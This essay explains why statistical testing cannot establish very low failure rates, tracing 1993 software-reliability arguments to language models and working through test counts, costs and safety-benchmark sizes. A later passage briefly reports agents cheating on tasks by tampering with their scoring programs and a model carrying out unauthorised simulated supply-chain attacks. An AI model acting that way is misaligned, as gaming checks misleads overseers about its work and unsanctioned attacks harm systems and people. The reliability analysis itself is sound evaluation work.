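# Limits of statistical testing for establishing very high reliability in language models

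## What was shown in 1993 about testing software for very high reliability

Statistical testing measures how often software fails. Testers run the software on random inputs, in the proportions real users would send them, and use the number of failures to estimate how often it will fail in real use. This works well when an occasional failure does no great harm, but is difficult when almost no failure is tolerable. A failure that happens once in a billion hours will not show up in any test of practical length, and a test without failures looks much the same whether the true rate is one failure in a billion hours or one in a million.

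By the early 1990s, computers were flying aircraft and protecting nuclear reactors, and engineers had specified very demanding reliability requirements. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. For a processor on urban trains, the limit was one failure in a trillion hours. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could show by testing that software met such requirements. Littlewood and Strigini, who worked at City University in London and a research institute in Pisa, argued the same that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

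The aviation figure is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that the system is only one of many critical systems on board. The target remains in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the usual practice for AI agents of reporting an average success rate on a set of tasks.

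Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write replies to the text they receive, raise the old question again. In a hypothetical case, a company lets such a model decide whether to release customer records. The model handles a million requests a day, and the company will tolerate one wrongful release a year. That allows one failure in 365 million requests, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per request. Can the company know before launch that its model is that reliable?

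### How a program can have a failure rate

Software does not wear out, and an ordinary program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time, right or wrong. Butler and Finelli granted that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. The randomness in when a program fails comes from outside it.

Suppose the company used a conventional program to release records, and the program failed on every request with an apostrophe in the surname and on no others. If one request in 10,000 has such a surname, and nobody can predict when the next will arrive, then each request has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. In a country where one surname in fifty has an apostrophe, the same program, unchanged, would fail 200 times as often.

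Engineers call the probabilities with which different requests occur in real use the *operational profile*. A *failure* is an output that breaks a requirement stated before testing, counted as yes or no. The *failure rate* is then the probability that one request, drawn from a stated kind of use, ends in failure:

p = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of request x under the operational profile, F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all possible requests. Many sources give the rate per hour instead, and the two figures can differ greatly. For example, one wrongful release a year is 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per request but about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

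Testers know neither term of that sum with certainty, because they cannot tell which inputs the program mishandles or which inputs will come next (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*). Engineers often call software faults "systematic" to distinguish them from "random" hardware breakdowns. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considered these terms very misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault produces a failure once the right input arrives, but the timing of that input is as uncertain as when a hardware part will break.

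Most of the calculations below also need *independent* tests, meaning that the result of one test doesn't change the chances of the next. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. It is easy to assume independence where it doesn't hold. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, assume it only where each task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier tasks.

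Because failures occur partly by chance, a test can't establish the exact failure rate, but it can make high rates implausible. A *95% upper bound* is a limit computed from test results by a rule that yields a limit at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. Bounds at other percentages are defined the same way. Littlewood gives the example of an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something calls on it. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, testers must see about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the true rate were higher than one in 1,000, a run that long without a failure would happen less than 1% of the time. For a rate of one in 10,000, they need about 46,000 demands. The number of demands needed grows in proportion to the reliability required, and testing is practical for modest targets.

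### Waiting for the first failure

Butler and Finelli called software "ultrareliable" if its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours. *Ultra-high reliability* has that meaning from here on. They called rates from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷ moderate.

The traditional check on such a number is life testing. Testers put a set of specimens to work under real operating conditions, wait, and write down when each one fails. Butler and Finelli took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure μ follows directly:

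μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

If n copies run in parallel and each one that fails is replaced with a new copy, the expected wait for r failures is μ · r/n. The expected waits for a single failure are as follows.

| Copies on test | Expected wait, hours | Expected wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 114,155 |
| 100 | 10⁸ | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ | 114 |

Fault-tolerant flight computers are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten of them.

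One failure is also weak evidence. In an appendix, Butler and Finelli examined how well such a test distinguishes a system that meets the target from one that is ten times worse. Suppose testers set the pass mark so that a good system has only a 5% chance of being rejected. If they stop at the first failure, the bad system passes more than half the time. Waiting for the third failure cuts that risk to about 1%, but the expected duration with 10,000 copies rises to 342 years. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems, which receive few inputs and can be tested much faster than real time.

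### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the wait

In real projects, programmers run a program until it fails, fix the cause and run it again, and the program usually becomes more reliable. *Reliability growth models* are statistical curves fitted to this history of failures. They predict the failure rate of the latest version, so that programmers don't have to test each version from scratch.

To see how far this would carry, Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan on six programs. One of them, known as A1, failed on 98% of inputs after the removal of one bug, on 10.7% after two, on 0.26% after three and on 0.077% after six. On a logarithmic scale they fitted a straight line to these points:

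ln p = 0.2358 − 1.415 k

where k is the number of bugs removed. On this line every repair divides the failure rate by about four, which is fast progress.

The target is still a long way off. A flight computer that reads its sensors ten times a second takes in 360,000 inputs on a 10-hour mission, so a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per mission means 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line drops below that level after 23 bugs. But programmers must see the 23rd bug before they can remove it, and its failure rate on the fitted line is 9.38 × 10⁻¹⁵. It would appear on average once in 1.07 × 10¹⁴ inputs, or once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. The last bugs in the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

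If anything, the calculation overestimates how quickly debugging improves reliability. Butler and Finelli assumed that a line through six points, all above 10⁻⁴, remains straight as far as 10⁻¹⁵. But A1's failure rate was already falling more slowly than the line, shrinking by a factor of only about 1.5 per repair between the third repair and the sixth.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowing in a command and control system under test. After every tenth failure, they used a growth model to estimate the mean time to the next failure and compared it with the total testing time so far. Littlewood later gave the unit of time as seconds of execution.

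| Failures so far | Total test time (s) | Estimated mean time to next failure (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 392.5 | 32.0 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490.4 | 41.9 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617.3 | 47.7 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 841.6 | 58.7 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

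Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the program's reliability improved less than fourfold, while the total test time grew nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini noted that this was one program and one model, but they had seen the pattern consistently in their own work. They explained that faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures are found early, and removing them improves reliability a lot. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less.

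The best evidence for this came from IBM, where an engineer named Adams studied the faults in nine large software products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many. The number of bugs repaired is therefore poor evidence of reliability.

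The last repair may also have introduced a new fault, and the earlier record gives no upper limit on how bad that fault could be. For safety-critical work, Littlewood recommended the cautious course of treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the time it has run without failure since the repair.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the program has run for t₀ hours without failing since its last repair. This is *failure-free testing*, the best result possible from testing. How much should anyone conclude from it?

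Littlewood and Strigini answered with Bayesian statistics. An observer starts with a *prior belief*, a probability distribution over the failure rate that he or she holds before seeing the tests, and revises it in the light of the results. Call the unknown rate per hour λ. The chance of a clean run of t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). An observer with no idea what λ might be can give every value the same weight, and after the clean run the revised belief about λ has the density t₀e^(−λt₀). To get the chance of surviving a further t hours, average e^(−λt) over that belief:

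P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

with the integral running from zero to infinity.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000. Its chance of completing a 10-hour mission is 99%, far short of the target, which was a failure chance of one in a billion. Its chance of lasting a million hours is about one in a thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see the program run that long without failing.

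The prior gives equal weight to every failure rate, however high. Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this was "rather unrealistic", and it would be an odd belief for an engineer who has watched a competent team build the system. But the choice of prior matters less than it might seem. This prior yields a 95% upper limit of about 3/t₀ on the failure rate, and the classical method, which uses no prior belief, gives the same figure.

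They also ran the calculation backwards to find what an observer must have believed beforehand for 1,000 hours of testing without failure to justify even odds of the program surviving a million hours. They described prior beliefs using gamma distributions, a standard two-parameter family of curves, and looked for ones that met this requirement. In one, the observer gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins. In another, the figure is 49.9%. The test raises the first observer's confidence by about four percentage points and the second's by a tenth of a point, so nearly all the final confidence was present before testing.

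This seems to me the more damaging of their two results, because it holds even if we accept the objection's premise. Strong prior knowledge can support the claim, but the claim then depends mainly on that knowledge, and its source has to be explained. Littlewood and Strigini considered mathematical proof and the record of the development process, and found neither strong enough to make up for what testing cannot show. Butler and Finelli found that running several separately written versions and letting them vote does not solve the problem either, because testing cannot show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

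### What can be built and what can be known

None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, complex products containing a lot of software. Before a large outage on January 15, 1990, the switches had reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes out of service per year. The evidence came from years of daily use of a great many copies, and nobody could have had it before then. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that even a team that achieved ultra-high reliability through the best design practice would not know it had succeeded until the product had run reliably for a very long time.

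Littlewood made the same distinction in 2000, with two examples. The safety records of recent airliners had borne out the claims their makers made before the aircraft entered service, but the Ariane 5 rocket, built by equally competent engineers, ended in disaster. Expert judgement about a system can be right, but it is hard to tell beforehand when it will be.

One practical consequence is to require less reliability from the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time let designers assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety-critical software, so the rest of the plant's safety had to come from separate protective equipment.

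### The authors' view in 2011

Almost two decades after their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message "still valid". Requirements had, if anything, tightened. The protection system of the UK EPR, a reactor proposed for Britain, was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier.

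Faster and cheaper machines could now simulate very long tests, so the number of tests was less of an obstacle than in 1993. The rest of the argument had changed less. Even a billion tests add little if it is uncertain whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions, or whether whatever judges success and failure is always correct.

They also pointed out that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Other writers, many of them sympathetic, had credited them with such a limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and how much testing they can pay for, and to claim the same limit for all systems "would be absurd".

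If Littlewood and Strigini were to rewrite the 1993 paper, they would mainly put more weight on confidence. A statement such as "this system fails less than once in a million hours" is never certain, and an honest assessor gives a probability that it is true. This emphasis was partly a reply to two groups of engineers. Some held that probabilities have no place in arguments about design faults. Others cited the 1993 result to defend the aviation industry's guidance, which sets no numerical failure rate for software and relies on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions. They thought it useful for a calculation to reveal, before a flight control system flies, that there is little ground for confidence in it. Littlewood has not given up on statistical evaluation, which he and Ladkin describe as an increasingly important technique in *Practical Statistical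 Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015).

### What is different about a language model

The 1993 arithmetic requires only inputs, outputs and a way to recognise a failure, so it applies to a language model as much as to a flight computer. Zhao also thinks that the concepts carry over to language models but that they become much harder to apply.

A flight computer reads numbers from a known set of sensors, whereas a language model accepts free text, so customers can word the same request in endless ways and be treated differently. The model's output is also partly random, so a failure may not recur when a tester repeats the request. Even at the setting meant to remove the randomness, the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 identical runs, according to *GYROval* (2026). No specification gives the right answer to every possible request, so people or other models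 have to judge many of the outputs, and they make mistakes. Some users are hostile and choose requests to get around the model's defences, so the failure rate they experience may not match the rate testers measured by sampling from an operational profile. Testing is easier in one respect, because thousands of copies of a model can work through test requests at once, whereas Butler and Finelli could hardly hope for ten flight computers.

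## Setting a target failure rate and counting the tests it needs

An organisation can set a target failure rate by dividing the number of failures it would tolerate in a period by the number of requests it expects in that period. For the company with the customer records, this gave a target of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per request.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the reverse calculation, multiplying a measured failure rate by the number of requests to predict how many failures a service will produce. At a million requests a day, a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would wrongly release about 100 records daily. The prediction also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper's narrowest definition covers only harmful replies, a wider one adds replies in which the model did not refuse when it should have, and the widest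 adds gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its replies. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. Over a million requests like the test prompts, about 61,000 replies from GPT-OSS and 141,000 from Gemma would count as failures under some definitions but not others.

A target of one failure a year is an average, and the company may want a stronger assurance. If the model fails at exactly the target rate, it has a 37% chance of getting through a year without a wrongful release and a 26% chance of making two or more. To have a 95% chance of a year without any, the company would need a failure rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly twenty times lower. It should decide which target it wants before testing starts, because the lower rate requires roughly twenty times as many tests.

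### What counts as one test

The unit matters as much as the number. A company can count failures per response, per conversation or per completed task, and the same model will have a different rate in each case. If a task takes k steps and each step fails independently with probability p, then

P(at least one failure in the task) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Butler and Finelli used this formula to turn failures per input into failures per mission. It also applies to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. An agent that makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 will make at least one mistake in 9.5% of its 100-step tasks and 63% of its 1,000-step tasks. If the company wants at most one task in 1,000 to contain a mistake, and tasks take 100 steps, the agent can make a mistake on only about one step in 100,000.

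In practice, steps are rarely independent. One mistake often leads to others in the same task, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer tasks and the formula overestimates the failure rate per task. However the mistakes are distributed, the rate per task can't exceed k times the average rate per step. An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it, so a failed step doesn't always make the task fail. When the harm depends on the outcome of the whole task, testing whole tasks is safer, although each test costs far more.

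Measuring failures over a larger unit, such as a conversation instead of a request, does not reduce the total amount of testing. If the company's requests arrive in conversations of ten, it handles 36.5 million conversations a year, and its target failure rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per conversation. It needs a tenth as many tests, but each test is ten times as long.

A more serious difficulty arises when a system's behavior depends on its earlier work. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considered a customer who wants to run a safety function on a commercial operating system. The function must fail less than once in ten million hours, and the customer has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. These hours are not separate trials, because what an operating system does at any moment depends on what has happened since it started. Ladkin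 therefore took each complete run from start-up to shutdown as one trial, with everything that reached the system in that time as its input. There are far fewer runs than hours, and hardly any two are alike. Ladkin concluded that establishing the system's reliability this way was close to infeasible.

An agent that keeps its memory for weeks presents the same problem. Ladkin gave the protection systems of some nuclear plants as examples of software that avoids it by returning to a known starting state after each use. The company can avoid it too by starting every release decision in a fresh session.

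Published results sometimes mix units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the report that Anthropic published with its model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four prompts, graders rated at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The observed rate per prompt is 4 out of 328, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. The number could be anywhere from four to twenty, so the observed rate per response is between 0.24% and 1.2%.

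### Three divided by the failure rate

Once the target and the unit are settled, the number of tests follows from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent tests all succeed. For a 95% upper bound, testers need n large enough that a model at the limit would have only a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the number of tests needed is about 4.6/p. Conversely, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ladkin tabulated the same numbers for the levels in an international standard for industrial safety systems. The strictest level for continuous operation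 is one failure in 100 million hours, and showing that a system meets it takes 300 million hours without a failure.

For the company's target, the rule gives about 1.1 billion failure-free tests at 95% confidence and 1.7 billion at 99%. The smaller figure equals three years of the company's traffic. Whatever a service's traffic volume, testers need three years' worth of requests without a failure to show at 95% confidence that it fails no more than once a year.

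Good models can also fail this test. A model that only just meets the target makes three mistakes on average over three years' worth of requests, so it will fail 95% of the time. A model with a tenth of the target failure rate still has a 26% chance of failing. To be 95% sure of passing, the company needs a model whose failure rate is almost 60 times lower than the target.

These counts assume that the tests are independent, the failure rate stays constant, the test requests have the same distribution as real ones, and the testers recognise every failure. Ladkin insisted that users of the rule establish these conditions rigorously. In tests of language models, graders make mistakes and many requests resemble each other, so the counts here are minimums.

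### When some tests fail

Testers can still put an upper bound on the failure rate if they see a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. The rule of three is the version of this bound for zero failures. For small p, the test counts are as follows.

| Failures seen | Tests needed, 95% | Tests needed, 99% | For the company's target, 95% |
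|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 4.6/p | 1.1 billion |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 6.6/p | 1.7 billion |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 8.4/p | 2.3 billion |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 10.0/p | 2.8 billion |

The extra tests make a model that beats the target more likely to pass. If the company plans from the start for 2.8 billion tests and allows three failures, a model with a failure rate one-tenth of the target passes 99% of the time instead of 74%.

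*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing control software trained by trial and error, gives exact counts for a looser target. To show at 90% confidence that the software fails in no more than 5% of runs, an evaluator needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. A test with 100 failures needs 2,275 runs, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%. A system that is only slightly better than required therefore needs a long test to pass.

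These counts are valid only if the testers choose a row before they begin. Suppose the company plans for no failures, but keeps testing up to the next row's count each time it sees more failures than the current row allows, and gives up only after more than three failures. A model exactly at the target rate would pass any one row 5% of the time, but with four chances it passes about 11% of the time. If the company never gave up, the model would be certain to pass eventually. Even if every result is recorded honestly, the chance of passing rises because the testers stop when the record happens to look good and continue when it looks bad.

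GS and colleagues suggest that evaluators start with a few runs and add more only while a pass still seems achievable. This is a sensible way to save effort, but using it with the counts above gives less than the stated confidence.

A company can make the same mistake with new versions. If it tests 20 versions of a model that all fail at exactly the target rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes the test without a failure, and the company will want to release that version.

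The company can account for repeated looks at the results in two ways. It can fix the number of looks in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With four looks at 1.25% each, the number of failure-free tests required rises from 3.0/p to 4.4/p, or about 1.6 billion in the example. Or it can use intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents a tool that does this for conventional programs, and points out that two of the standard formulas, the Hoeffding and Wilson bounds, hold only at a fixed sample size. Stopping early because of a failure is harmless if the plan allows none, since the model has already failed the test.

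### What the tests cost

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. If a request in the example, including the customer's file, takes 1,000 tokens and the model's decision takes 200, each test costs two cents.

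Human grading costs much more. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) put it at $5 to $50 per item in *Understanding Understanding*. They estimated that showing that a model almost never gives a ridiculous answer would often take 10,000 questions. At $10 a question, the grading would cost $100,000, which they considered prohibitive because the work has to be repeated every time the model changes.

The table applies the two-cent and ten-dollar figures to tests without a failure. It assumes the company can run a million tests a day, which is the capacity its service needs anyway.

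| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound per request | Wrongful releases a year at that bound | Model charges | Human grading | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 million | $20 | $10,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 11,000 | $2,000 | $1 million | 2.4 hours |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 110 | $200,000 | $100 million | 10 days |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 | $20 million | $10 billion | 2.7 years |

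A large company could afford the model charges for a billion tests, but not the wages of people to read the answers. Above roughly 100,000 tests, a program or another model has to do nearly all the grading, and its mistakes then limit what the tests can show.

Researchers already run millions of tests where a program can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used evaluations of a million questions built from templates of school mathematics problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% correct, or one failure in 100,000. Where a model made no mistakes on a template, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ for its failure rate. The rule of three would give 3 × 10⁻⁶, because it uses 95% confidence, while 5.3/n is the formula for 99.5%. Both figures are below one in 100,000. For the company, a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would still allow about 1,100 wrongful releases a year.

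### Systems used rarely and tested fast

The number of tests depends on how often people use a system, while the time they take depends on how fast testers can run them. This is why Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems. Let K be the number of inputs the system receives per unit of time in real use, t the length of a mission, P the permitted chance of failure on a mission, and R the time needed to test one input. The expected wait for the first failure is then

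test time ≈ R · K · t / P

The formula doesn't require tests to run at the pace of real use. Butler and Finelli fixed R at a tenth of a second and the chance of failure on a 10-hour mission at one in a billion, and varied K.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
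| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a month makes very few decisions in ten hours, so each decision can be much less reliable for the same risk per mission. Sixteen days of testing would be practical. These times are the average wait for one failure, and a failure-free test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

Butler and Finelli did not think the exception would help much. Engineers cannot choose K, and a flight control system needs about ten inputs a second or more. Slow systems usually do more work on each input, so R tends to rise as K falls. Testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. Debugging would still be slow, since they estimated that the last bug in the program A1 would take 42 years to appear in a system with one input a minute, even when tested a thousand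 times faster than real time.

Language models can be tested quickly because many identical copies can run at once, and a failure in any of them is evidence about them all. The company could finish its 1.1 billion tests in 11 days instead of three years if it used a hundred times the capacity of its own service. It would still need the same number of tests and pay the same model charges of about $22 million.

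Volume of use varies widely between applications, and the number of tests needed varies with it. The company's million requests a day come to about 12 a second, roughly the pace of a flight computer. If a small firm used the same model for 1,000 requests a day and also tolerated one wrongful release a year, its target failure rate would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per request. It would need 1.1 million tests, which would cost about $22,000 and take about a day at a million tests a day. A chatbot with a billion requests a day and the same tolerance would need 1.1 trillion tests, at a cost of $22 billion. Of these two uses, only the small firm's falls within Butler and Finelli's exception.

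Tests also have to finish before the model is out of date. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Fable 5.1 and its safety tests, on September 1, 2026. By December, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2. A company that follows Littlewood's advice and treats each changed version as a new program has to start counting again with every release. A three-year test is useless for a model that its maker replaces within months. An 11-day test is possible, but the company would have to pay for it several times a year.

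### What public test suites can establish

Most published safety tests are far smaller than any of this. Kaur examined eight widely used suites, which are fixed sets of prompts that researchers give to many models. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts. StrongREJECT has 313, HarmBench 400 and AdvBench 520. The largest is a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. The suites measure different things, since XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur compared them on one scale because people cite all of them to support the same kind of claim about safety.

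Kaur calculated the chance that a model with a harmful output rate of p would produce no harmful outputs in a suite of n tests. Kaur calls this false certification. The chances below are (1 − p)ⁿ, in percent.

| True rate of harm | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
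| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

If a model produced harmful output once in 100 prompts, testing it on AdvBench would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the rate were one in 10,000, the model would still get a perfect score about 95% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the rate is below one in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below one in 10,000.

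A developer can use the same arithmetic to work out what it can claim after a perfect score. Kaur listed several claims, from weakest to strongest, with the number of prompts each one requires.

| Claim after no harmful outputs | If the rate in question is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has a 95% upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
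| The odds of safety double | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of safety rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of safety rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rows about odds compare the hypothesis that the model has the failure rate at the head of the column with the hypothesis that it has half that rate. Telling these apart is harder than ruling out the higher rate, so changing the odds tenfold takes more prompts than keeping the chance of false certification below 5%. The top row requires no minimum number of prompts because any clean test yields some bound, though it may be weak. After 520 clean prompts, the bound is one harmful output in 174.

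How much evidence a developer should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator should require the hundredfold change in the bottom row. That takes 915 prompts for harm rates near 1%, which is easily feasible, but about 92,000 for rates near one in 10,000.

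Kaur wanted to correct both the critics who dismiss safety benchmarks as close to worthless and the developers who rely on them for rare harms. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to keep false certification below 5% for harms that occur about once in 100 prompts. With 520 prompts and a suspected rate of 1%, a perfect score carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. At a suspected rate of one in 10,000, however, the suites are too small by orders of magnitude, and one harmful output carries about 26 times as much evidence as a perfect score.

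Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%. A test using AdvBench would detect that improvement 22.6% of the time. A suite may therefore be large enough to show that a model's harm rate is below 1% but too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

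The harm rates in these calculations are assumptions, and so is Kaur's feasibility ceiling of 100,000 independent tests. With that ceiling, a clean result cannot double the odds of safety for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. The ceiling seems too low wherever a program can write and grade the tests, since 100,000 tests cost only $2,000 in model charges at the prices above. It is more realistic where people have to write or grade them. But even a ceiling of 10 million tests would lower the limit only to 1.4 in 10 million, still about fifty times the company's target.

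### Which rates are within reach

Developers rarely publish enough for a reader to work out these bounds. In nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests. Many statements instead compare one model with another. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. By contrast, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 in simulated security tests. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Neither comparison gives an upper bound on how often the model will fail in use.

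A week after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note to the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend). OpenAI wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Independent testers have published failure rates for some models. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which each agent attempts every variant five times. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mistakes in school mathematics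 are much rarer. On one problem template, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found failure rates of 0.025% for a small version of GPT-OSS, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for a mathematics model from the Qwen family.

The next table shows how much testing it takes to see failures at some of these rates, and how many tests without a failure would show that a model's rate was lower.

| Behaviour | Failure rate | Average tests per failure | Clean tests to show a lower rate, 95% |
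|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 13 | 36 |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 91 | 271 |
| Cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 | 373 |
| Mathematics errors, GPT-OSS | 0.025% | 3,900 | 11,800 |
| Wrongful releases, the company's target | 0.00000027% | 365 million | 1.1 billion |

Testers can measure any of the published rates in an afternoon if a program does the grading. The longest of these runs, 11,800 short questions, would cost about $240 at two cents each, although agent tasks cost more because they take many steps. The lowest cheating rate in the table, one task in 125, is about three million times the company's target. Cheating and wrongly releasing customer records are different behaviours, so the same model may do the second far less often. But the company cannot find out how much less often from a test of similar size. If it ran 373 release requests without a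 failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.8%, or about 8,000 wrongful releases a day.

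## How grading errors limit what tests can show

All these counts assume that the testers recognise every failure, yet the company cannot afford to have people grade a billion outputs.

The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is a failure. An ordinary program is by far the cheapest judge, but it can grade only tasks with answers it can check. The mathematics questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, for example, come from templates with blanks for names and numbers. A program that fills in the blanks can also calculate the right answer, so nobody has to read the roughly 100,000 variants of each template.

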